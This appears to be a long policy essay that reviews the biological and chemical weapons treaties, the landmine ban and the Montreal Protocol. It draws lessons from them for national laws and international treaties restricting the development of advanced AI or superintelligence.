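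Under the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, states take complaints to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. Neutral states led by Sweden's Alva Myrdal wanted to keep the veto out of fact-finding, but they gave up. No state used the procedure until 2022, when Russia made accusations about laboratories in Ukraine and the Council declined to investigate.

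Sims considers 1971 a missed opportunity. The Soviet Union would probably not have joined a treaty with real inspections, though, given its resistance to inspections in the nuclear test talks. The parties did promise in the 1972 treaty to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and they completed it 21 years later.

### Purpose and quantity

Vaccine developers need anthrax bacteria and water companies need chlorine, so a treaty can't ban either one outright. The 1972 treaty bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The 1993 treaty applies a similar rule to toxic chemicals and the substances used to make them. Lawyers call this approach the general-purpose criterion.

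For example, doctors inject tiny doses of botulinum toxin to treat muscle spasms. A hospital may keep a few vials, but a company with several kilograms would find it very hard to name a peaceful purpose for that amount. With chlorine, the quantity alone proves little. A waterworks may lawfully hold 50 tonnes, but a single cylinder is a chemical weapon if an army plans to drop it on a village.

The general purpose criterion in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers substances that nobody has invented yet. Soviet chemists secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents from the 1970s onwards. The convention banned them as weapons from the day it took effect, although its lists of chemicals included none of them until 2020. A compute threshold for AI models lacks this flexibility, because it would not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

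However, the criterion requires someone to judge the owner's intent, and defensive research can look much like preparation for an attack. For example, a laboratory may grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine against it. The criterion would also be a poor basis for an AI ban, because most people who want to build superintelligence have peaceful aims, such as curing diseases.

### The duty to pass national criminal laws

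Because treaties bind only states, the 1972 treaty requires each party to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. The 1993 treaty explicitly requires criminal laws, which must also cover a country's own nationals abroad.

Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974, a year before it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention. The act is a few pages long and copies the treaty's test almost word for word. It makes it a crime to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain an agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. The maximum sentence is life in prison, and prosecutions in England require the attorney general's consent.

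If police found a chemist with a large amount of ricin, a poison from castor beans, prosecutors would have to show that no peaceful purpose justified that much of it. They would not have to prove that the chemist had chosen a victim.

In 2001 Parliament extended the act to British people and companies operating abroad. ControlAI's draft, by contrast, exempts work done wholly abroad.

These laws are useful against private groups and individuals, but they do little against a government that breaks the treaty, because the police are unlikely to raid a laboratory that their own ministry of defence runs in secret.

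### The Soviet breach

The Soviet Union helped write the 1972 treaty and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. Soon after signing, it began to greatly expand its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that about 60,000 people worked in the whole Soviet programme at its height in the late 1980s. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. By Alibek's account, one factory in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime production. According to Wampler, the American stockpile that Nixon gave up included a little over 200 pounds of anthrax. Some of Alibek's figures are hard to confirm, but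 other defectors and later Russian admissions confirm that the programme was very large.

Other governments had a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States disputed this because the victims seemed to have inhaled the spores, and by 1981 it had approached Moscow three times under the treaty's consultation clause. Sims thinks the United States should have called a meeting of all the parties, an option they had agreed to in 1980. Such a meeting might have embarrassed the Soviet Union but could not have forced it to open the plant.

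Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and ordered it shut down. Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but it never let them into its main military biological laboratories. A history by NTI says only that the programme "supposedly" closed in 1992.

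Suspicion of the Americans may have encouraged the Soviet breach. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins against Nixon's orders, and Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. The programme was already expanding by then, so the revelations can't explain how it began. But without inspections, neither government had a good way to find out whether the other had stopped.

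South Africa also violated the treaty, running a secret programme in the 1980s that was much smaller than the Soviet Union's. Iraq produced anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War, but it had signed the treaty without ratifying it.

### Inspections under the chemical treaty

Governments accepted far more intrusive checks in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had dropped the Soviet objection to challenge inspections in 1987, and Iraq's gas attacks had shown that a ban on use was not enough. The treaty took effect in April 1997, and 193 states had joined by 2025.

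The treaty also gives non-member countries a reason to join. Since 2000 it has barred members from trading certain chemicals with non-members, including substances that civilian industry needs. American chemical companies feared losing sales if the United States stayed out and urged the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so five days before the treaty took effect.

Each member declares its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and any civilian factory that handles listed chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague, then check the declarations. Suppose an ink factory bought 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a solvent that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The ink it sold contained 30 tonnes, and 3 tonnes are still in its tanks:

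40 − 30 − 3 = 7 tonnes missing

The inspectors would want to know where the 7 tonnes went.

This method works much less well for biology. Bacteria that double every half hour double 20 times in ten hours, which multiplies them about a million times. With enough nutrients, a milligram could become a kilogram overnight. A laboratory can therefore keep tiny, lawful samples, make a large batch when it wants one, and destroy it before anyone visits.

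If a member suspects cheating at an undeclared site, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. In Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement, a single veto would be enough to stop an inspection. The host of a chemical inspection can cover sensitive equipment and has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. No member has requested a challenge inspection. A request might reveal secret intelligence, and it would embarrass the accuser if the inspectors found nothing.

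The treaty's best result is the destruction of the declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents from eight countries. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in 2017. The United States had about 28,000 tonnes and finished in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. OPCW inspectors monitored the work, so other governments did not have to rely on either country's own account.

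Inspectors can count only what a country declares or what they find. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. In 2017, the OPCW certified that Russia's declared stock had been destroyed. The next year, Britain blamed Russia for the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, but Russia denies responsibility.

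The OPCW still had an advantage over the Security Council in dealing with Syria, because Russia had no veto there. After Russia vetoed an extension of the joint OPCW-UN investigation in the Security Council in 2017, OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organisation identify the attackers itself. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. This was a mild punishment for killing people with nerve gas, but the biological weapons treaty has nothing similar.

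### The talks on verifying the biological treaty

In 1994 the parties to the biological treaty agreed on a mandate to negotiate measures to strengthen it, as Dando and Whitby (2024) recount in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*. By March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text for a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits and investigations.

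The talks collapsed in July 2001, when President George W. Bush's administration rejected the protocol. The administration doubted that the protocol could verify compliance, and feared that it would interfere with defensive research and expose companies' confidential information. The first objection had some force, because a laboratory can grow and destroy bacteria quickly. But supporters said the text did not promise full verification. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg of the Federation of American Scientists told Congress that the protocol's weaknesses came largely from earlier American demands, and that it protected confidential information better than the chemical treaty, which the United States had already joined.

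That September, The New York Times revealed secret American projects that made the concern about defensive research easier to understand. One involved building a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. A foreign inspector might not have accepted officials' description of the work as defensive.

Shortly before the collapse, Sims counted 40 to 50 governments that could have adopted the protocol without the United States, and urged them to do so. They did not, and if they had, Russia and China would probably have stayed out too.

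The parties put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they created a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of their report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Agreement is less close than that figure suggests, because no part of the report is final until every government accepts the whole.

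Russia and Iran have objected to parts of the report in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned language about legally binding verification. Governments also disagree about exports. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to remain free to refuse transfers that could help someone make a weapon.

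The working group has five days of meetings left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it must report to a review conference in 2027. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, has warned that failure could send the parties "back to square one". If the group succeeds, the parties would have a scientific advisory body and a new group to discuss verification, but they would still have no inspectors.

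## Landmines: national laws first, treaty within three years

An antipersonnel mine is a small bomb that explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. The United States took the first step against these mines by halting its exports of them in 1992. In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban them by law. In December 1997, less than three years later, 122 governments signed a treaty against using, making, storing or trading them. The United States, China and Russia never joined the treaty, and in the winter of 2025–26 five of Russia's neighbours became the first states to leave it.

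### From an export halt to a national ban

In the late 1980s surgeons for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) were treating large numbers of civilians wounded by mines, especially near the borders of Cambodia and Afghanistan. In 1992 six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). That October Congress stopped American exports of antipersonnel mines for one year, a measure initiated by Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat. Human Rights Watch, one of the six founders, calls this the first significant measure by any country to control the weapon and says it gave the new campaign "a tremendous boost".

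Other governments copied the export halt. In 1993, Congress extended it for three more years, and the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution asking every state to declare its own moratorium. France stopped exporting mines that year, and Italy halted sales and production in 1994, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Commemorating the 20th Anniversary of the Negotiation, Adoption and Signing* (2017). An export halt had little effect on an army, which could keep its own mines. The United States produced more than four million new ones between 1985 and 1996.

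Belgium halted exports of landmines in 1993. Campaigners set up a Belgian branch of the ICBL that year and recruited members of parliament the next, and parliament passed a domestic ban on 9 March 1995. A second law, in June 1996, widened it into a complete ban on use, storage, manufacture and transfer. Landmine Monitor's *Belgium Mine Ban Policy* notes that Belgium had stopped making mines in 1990, so the ban closed no factories.

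In Austria, the national Red Cross drafted the law with help from the ICRC and collected 120,000 signatures for it. The army had already destroyed its stock of about 116,000 mines and mainly wanted to keep its antitank mines and its Claymores, which a soldier can set off by hand to spray steel fragments in one direction. The drafters exempted these, and the defence minister then supported the bill, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe/Central Asia*. The ban took effect on 1 January 1997, and offenders, including negligent ones, faced up to two years in prison.

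The US Senate also tried to restrict the use of mines. In August 1995 it voted 67 to 27 for a one-year moratorium on using them, except in marked minefields along international borders, as the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs 1-Year Ban on Land Mines* reported. The moratorium became law in February 1996 but was not due to take effect for three years. In 1998, before it did, Congress let the president waive it.

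### The weak result of 1996

The 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set some rules for mines. Its members met from September 1995 to May 1996 to improve them. They made decisions by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. More than 40 states supported a total ban by the end, but the members agreed only on new restrictions.

The American delegation had promoted "smart" mines, which destroy themselves after a set time, usually between 4 and 48 hours. The revised rules defined an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The ICRC feared that governments would use the word "primarily" as a loophole. For example, an army could claim that a mine's main purpose was to protect its antitank mines from enemy engineers, even if the mine would kill anyone who walked past.

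The U.S. State Department argued in a factsheet that important states staying out of the full ban would probably accept the weaker rules, and pointed out that China had already ratified them. Campaigners thought the rules did too little to be worth much, no matter which states accepted them.

### Fourteen months from invitation to signature

Canada invited the states that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby, who were later part of the ICRC's delegation at the negotiations, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that the request surprised the governments in the room.

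Austria wrote the draft treaty. Its diplomats borrowed wording from existing treaties wherever they could, to shorten arguments over the text, and sent the draft to other governments through their embassies. About 70 states sent comments. Human Rights Watch thinks Austria's own ban gave it the credibility to write the draft and host the first meeting about it. This is good evidence that a national law can help to produce a treaty, though Canada led the process without having passed such a law.

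| Meeting | Governments | What the ICBL and the ICRC did |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa, October 1996 | 50, plus 24 observers | Both backed Axworthy's invitation at once |
| Vienna, February 1997 | 111 | Both asked Austria to delete the word "primarily" |
| Bonn, April 1997 | 121 | The ICRC proposed detailed rules for national laws |
| Brussels, June 1997 | 156, of which 97 signed a declaration for a full ban | The ICRC asked states to keep a deadline for clearing minefields |
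| Oslo, September 1997 | Signatories of the Brussels declaration had votes | The ICBL secured a promise of help for survivors |
| Ottawa, December 1997 | 122 signed the treaty | The ICBL had won the Nobel Peace Prize in October |

The Oslo talks differed from the UN talks mainly in their voting rules. Only governments that had endorsed the Brussels declaration could vote, and if they could not reach consensus, two-thirds of them could decide. Everyone else, including the ICBL and the ICRC, attended as an observer.

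The United States had first tried to move the subject to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, another forum that works by consensus. It decided to take a full part in the Oslo talks only weeks before they began. Its three main demands were to keep using mines in Korea, to exempt antipersonnel mines packed together with antitank mines, and to have the option to postpone the treaty's main duties for nine years. The other governments refused all three. The United States could have blocked the treaty alone under the rules of the UN talks, but in Oslo it could only decline to sign. President Clinton did so on 17 September, the day before the conference formally adopted the text.

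Diana, Princess of Wales, had visited mine victims in Angola and Bosnia that year, and her death on 31 August, the day before the Oslo conference opened, also brought the campaign enormous unplanned press attention.

### What the treaty demands

Each member promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, store or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The definition of these mines no longer includes the word "primarily". Each member has four years to destroy its stocks and ten years to clear its minefields, though badly affected countries can ask for more time. Members may keep a small number of mines to train people to find and remove them.

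The treaty allows no reservations. At the negotiations in Oslo, one government wanted permission to use mines temporarily "under exceptional circumstances", and several wanted to allow reservations during armed conflict. The majority thought that an exception for war would defeat the purpose of a treaty about weapons of war.

The treaty needed 40 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. Some governments thought this was too many, and the ICRC reminded them that the Geneva Conventions had needed only two. Others wanted more than 40, because they were giving up a means of defence. The fortieth ratification came in September 1998 and the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999. If it had required ratification by specific named states, as the nuclear test ban treaty does, it would probably still not be in force.

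Governments disagreed most about verification. Germany and others wanted to discuss inspections like those in disarmament treaties. The ICRC advised them not to let this delay the ban, since states had largely respected earlier weapons bans that had no inspectors. The final text requires annual reports and allows fact-finding missions. In practice, the ICBL, which publishes the annual survey Landmine Monitor, has done much of the checking.

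### Mines destroyed and people hurt

By the end of 2025, 94 member states had destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* estimates that the world's arsenals held 100 to 200 million mines when governments signed the treaty, so members have destroyed between a quarter and just over half of that number. About 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor now lists 12 possible producers, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making them.

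Legal trade in landmines had almost disappeared before the treaty took effect, because the main exporters had adopted moratoria. In declarations made between 1999 and 2004, treaty members reported earlier imports of 2.9 million mines from the United States, 1.4 million from China and just over 1 million from Russia or the Soviet Union, according to Human Rights Watch. The best-known recent exception came in November and December 2024, when the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, apparently reversing the policy it had followed since 1992. Iran has also advertised mines for export.

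The record on casualties is less clear. In 1995 the usual estimate was 26,000 people killed or maimed each year, but this was not a count. The casualties recorded by Landmine Monitor fell to around 3,500 in 2013, rose above 8,000 in 2016 during the wars in Syria, Yemen and elsewhere, and went from 6,279 in 2024 to 6,929 in 2025, the highest since 2020. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, so two countries outside the treaty accounted for half the 2025 total.

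These figures also include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and from mines that armed groups make themselves. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the casualties recorded in 2024, about a quarter of the total and three times as many as in 2020. The figures are consistent with the treaty having protected people where governments obey it. But they rise and fall mostly with wars, and nobody can count the people who would have stepped on the mines that members destroyed.

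### Whether states outside the treaty changed

Supporters argue that the treaty made mines shameful even for governments that did not sign it. The political scientist Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) makes this argument in detail, with the United States as a leading example.

The United States did change its conduct a great deal. It made its export ban permanent in 1997 and has apparently manufactured no antipersonnel mines since about then. Clinton promised to stop using them outside Korea by 2003, with some exceptions. In 1998 he also promised to join the treaty by 2006 if the armed forces had found alternatives. Human Rights Watch identified 47 American firms that had helped to make mines, and campaigners asked them to give up the work. Nineteen agreed, starting with Motorola, but others, including General Electric and Lockheed Martin, did not.

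It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused. The export halt came five years before the treaty. The army had stocked up after the Gulf War of 1991, and a 1994 Pentagon document projected no new production until at least 2004. American policy has also changed with the president. Donald Trump loosened the limits on use in 2020, and Joe Biden returned to something close to Barack Obama's policy in 2022, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy*.

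China is an even weaker example. The monitor still lists it as a producer, and although it is not known to be making antipersonnel mines now, it has not promised to stop. A government with no current use for a weapon can act as if it had given it up. A war in which the weapon seems useful is a better test. Russia has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's government has laid more as its civil war has worsened.

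### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and two weeks later Finland said it also planned to leave. All five countries border Russia. They cited the worsening "security situation in our region" and argued that they should not deny themselves a weapon Russia was free to use against them. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. In November Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Europe was planning for antipersonnel mines again.

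Cuba had given much the same reason for never joining. It told Landmine Monitor in the late 1990s that it needed mines as long as the United States threatened it. For a small country beside a hostile large one, a minefield is a cheap way to slow an invasion. Such countries would give up more by joining the treaty than Belgium or Austria had, with no guarantee that their neighbour would give up its mines too.

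Ukraine, which is also a member, announced in June 2025 that it would withdraw. Under the treaty, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. The drafters argued at length over this rule, since a government is most likely to want to leave when the ban matters most. Ukraine then told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing. Landmine Monitor calls this unlawful because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

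The ban still legally binds Ukraine but has done little to restrain it. Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stocks, and Landmine Monitor found that Ukrainian forces have since used mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged other governments to condemn both the withdrawals and the attempted suspension, arguing that the laws of war are of no use if states can drop them once a war begins.

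Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives over a wide area. MAG (2026), a British mine-clearance charity, notes that this treaty was modelled on the landmine ban. Willing states negotiated it outside the CCW, finished it in 2008 and required only 30 ratifications to bring it into force. The United States, China and Russia also stayed out of this treaty. Lithuania was the first member to leave, in March 2025. Its government said Russia was using cluster munitions in Ukraine and Lithuania needed every effective means of defence. The other four countries that left the landmine treaty had never joined the cluster treaty.

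Lithuania's first withdrawal may have made the later ones easier by showing that a European democracy could leave such a treaty with few consequences. Fear of Russia would also explain all the withdrawals without the first influencing the others. But the four ministers did act together, so governments can copy each other's exits as readily as they copied moratoria in 1993.

The landmine treaty has still lost few members overall. It had 166 in December 2025. Five have since left and Lebanon has joined, leaving the 162 that MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports.

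### An AI ban without the United States and China

Disarmament Diplomacy reported that on the day the landmine treaty took effect, the Belgian foreign minister, Erik Derycke, said nobody would persuade Russia and China to sign without persuading the United States first. None of the three has signed since. The treaty could do without them because each member's promise has value by itself. If Mozambique lays no mines, fewer people there lose their legs, whatever the American army does in Korea. But a promise by Mozambique not to build superintelligence would protect nobody, because Mozambique was not going to build it anyway.

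A similar treaty for AI, such as the coalition of the willing that British legislators have proposed, would therefore have to work mainly by putting pressure on the two countries outside it. It could have a source of pressure that the landmine campaign lacked, because almost any workshop can make a mine, but the most advanced AI chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. If the Netherlands joined an AI treaty that copied the landmine treaty's ban on helping others do what it forbids, ASML might have to stop selling its lithography machines to any chipmaker that supplied a forbidden training run.

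American allies have read the existing clause less strictly than that. When Canada ratified the landmine treaty, it declared that its soldiers would not violate the clause by taking part in a UN operation alongside an army that used mines. The Dutch government would face a much larger conflict with the United States over ASML, and it relies on American help for its defence.

An AI treaty could not rely on the landmine treaty's light verification either. When an army lays mines, people eventually step on them, and doctors and reporters can see the results, but a secret training run leaves no casualties for a group like the ICBL to count.

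Mines, like the biological weapons that Nixon renounced, were also easier to give up than advanced AI would be, because many soldiers doubted their value. In the 1990s the ICRC asked military officers to review how mines had performed in past wars. The officers concluded that the harm to people far outweighed the mines' "limited military utility", and 55 other officers from 19 countries endorsed this conclusion. Their support made it much easier to persuade defence ministries to accept a ban. The five withdrawals from the treaty suggest that even the military judgement about mines depended on the threats a country faced.

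Congress's action on landmines is a somewhat better precedent than the treaty. Congress halted American mine exports before any treaty existed, and the halt lasted 32 years under presidents who refused to sign one. A law against developing superintelligence would not need a treaty either. But the halt applied only to exports. The American armed forces could still keep and use their mines, and the senators' attempt to restrict use failed. American AI policy has so far followed the same pattern, restricting exports of the best chips but not the size of the models American companies may train.

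## Ozone-depleting chemicals: national bans, then a treaty that tightened

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once put into spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. They destroy ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and several national governments followed. In 1987 a treaty called the Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in CFCs, and by 1992 its members had agreed to end nearly all production. Every UN member has since joined, including the United States, China and Russia, which stayed out of the landmine treaty.

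### Spray cans first

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

Legislators in a dozen American states soon introduced bills to regulate CFCs, as Maxwell and Briscoe recount in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). Oregon acted first, in June 1975, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Its law banned shops from selling most CFC sprays after 1 March 1977, but exempted medical ones. About 1% of Americans lived in Oregon, so the law's direct effect was small.

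Some companies acted before the government did. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and others copied it. Figures in the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) show that CFC releases from American spray cans fell from 511 million pounds (232,000 tonnes) in 1973 to about 300 million pounds (136,000 tonnes) in 1977. The federal ban on CFC propellants in "non-essential" sprays began only in October 1978.

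The ban cost consumers little because pumps and other propellants already existed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission reported an estimate that the aerosol industry might lose up to $267 million a year for four years, but that consumers might save up to $240 million a year (CPSC 1977).

Sweden banned CFC sprays in January 1978. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) calls this the first national regulation of CFCs. Canada and Norway adopted similar bans by the early 1980s. In 1980, the European Community adopted a milder policy that froze CFC production capacity and required a 30% cut in aerosol use, so its companies could keep selling CFCs for sprays.

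These bans did little to prepare for a wider one. Maxwell and Briscoe say that American public interest waned once spray cans no longer contained CFCs. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the earlier decline in CFC use. The bans also prompted little research. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found few patents or scientific papers on CFC substitutes before 1987.

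The aerosol ban gave American producers a grievance against their foreign competitors. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the ban, while European companies kept producing.

### A treaty with no limits in it

When governments began negotiating in the early 1980s, each side wanted the world to adopt the rule it already had. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a ban on CFC sprays. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which would have restricted it little because its factories had spare capacity. National laws gave both sides something to propose but also made them less willing to compromise.

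The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 set no limits on any chemical. Governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange data, and created a procedure for adding protocols. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Nobody had predicted it, and scientists disagreed about the cause.

### Why American producers changed sides

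According to the physicist Art Hobson, an alliance of 500 American companies that made or used CFCs came out in favour of international regulation in September 1986, after 12 years of opposition. Its most important member was DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone treaties, says in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that the companies were thinking of something like a freeze at current emissions.

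American companies had reason to expect limits at home whatever other countries did. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had formally found that CFCs from refrigerators, air conditioners and other products were a danger, which obliged it to act under the Clean Air Act. The Reagan administration did not act, so the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. The EPA settled by accepting a deadline for a decision on domestic production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that this helped to bring about the treaty, because without a treaty only American companies would have lost the right to use CFCs.

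NRDC is describing the success of its own lawsuit, but Maxwell and Briscoe found the same fear inside the industry. DuPont's environmental manager and the head of the alliance both thought strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless companies acted first. DuPont later backed the 50% cut partly because it preferred a weaker treaty to a faster American phase-out.

DuPont could also hope to profit. CFCs had become a poor business because there were too many factories and real prices had not risen for more than a decade. The likely substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay such prices voluntarily, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. DuPont said it could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years if it had the necessary incentives (DuPont, 1986).

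Historians disagree about how far along the substitutes were. In Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Roger Pielke Jr. argues that they made regulation possible, noting that DuPont patented a process for making the leading candidate, HFC-134a, in 1980. Parson, by contrast, writes that chemists had known of plausible substitutes since the 1970s but had not shown that they would work in any major use. DuPont had stopped its research when the threat of regulation receded around 1980. In Parson's account, the important advances came only after governments had agreed on the 50% cut.

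Parson traces the story of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 paper, apparently by Maxwell, that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor. Maxwell's 1997 article with Briscoe is more careful and describes DuPont's progress as limited.

Dugoua's figures mostly support Parson. She counted patents and papers that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with those on industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% and papers by about 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of 135% and 180%. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would probably have filed a burst of patents immediately after the treaty, but the number grew gradually. However, the counts don't measure how confident executives already were in 1986 that research would succeed,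 and that confidence may have been enough to change their position.

Parson attributes the companies' 1986 announcement to scientific evidence of the risk, not to the availability of substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit and the threat of domestic rules. Only NRDC gives its lawsuit a leading role. These explanations are reasonably compatible, since the science made some regulation likely and the fear of acting alone gave American companies a reason to want international rules.

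Their support had limits. Parson recalls American companies protesting loudly against anything beyond a freeze until early 1988, although Smith (1998) says that between 1986 and 1988 DuPont lobbied to strengthen the agreement. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Congress was then considering bills that went beyond the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

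### From half to zero in five years

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Rich countries had to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998.

Because the baseline was a recent year, a country that produced more before the talks could hope for a larger allowance after them. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) found evidence that producers did raise output for this reason, and that this increased world production overall.

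The members tightened the timetable in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. Apart from small exemptions, a rich country's permitted use of the original five CFCs, as a share of its 1986 level, changed as follows.

| Year | Under the 1987 text | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

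National policy was again ahead of the treaty before the Copenhagen meeting. President George H. W. Bush had announced that the United States would stop production by the end of 1995, and DuPont had encouraged the EPA to speed up.

The members could move this quickly because the treaty lets them change the timetable for a listed chemical by "adjustment". They try to reach consensus first, but if they fail, a large enough majority can decide. The change binds every member, even those that voted against it, without a new round of ratification. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect for all members on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The members have used both procedures, and the list has grown from 8 chemicals to more than 90, according to the chief American negotiator, Benedick (2005).

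Expert panels gave the treaty's members reasons to tighten its limits. Members must review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, based on the latest science, technology and economics. The panels on technology included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who learned from one another how to replace them. Parson argues in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology) that this exchange helped keep companies' reductions ahead of the legal timetable. The electronics industry, for example, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped needing to clean them, before DuPont could sell it a new solvent.

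### Time and money for poorer countries

Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of CFCs, but use was growing rapidly elsewhere, and a boom in refrigerators in China and India could have undone the cuts. The 1987 treaty let developing countries with low use per person delay their cuts for ten years. Many still saw no reason to pay for more expensive chemicals made by Western companies.

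In London in 1990, rich countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the treaty the next year and India the year after. By July 2007, donors had contributed $2.27 billion, according to Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). Poorer countries had more time to comply, but they accepted the same final limit as everyone else, so CFC factories could not move there permanently.

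### How a trade ban can tip states into joining

Members also had to stop importing CFCs from states outside the treaty, as UNEP's *Article 4* sets out. Restrictions on exports to those states and on imports of products containing CFCs were to follow. Negotiators also considered banning products made with CFCs, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, but experts found this was not feasible.

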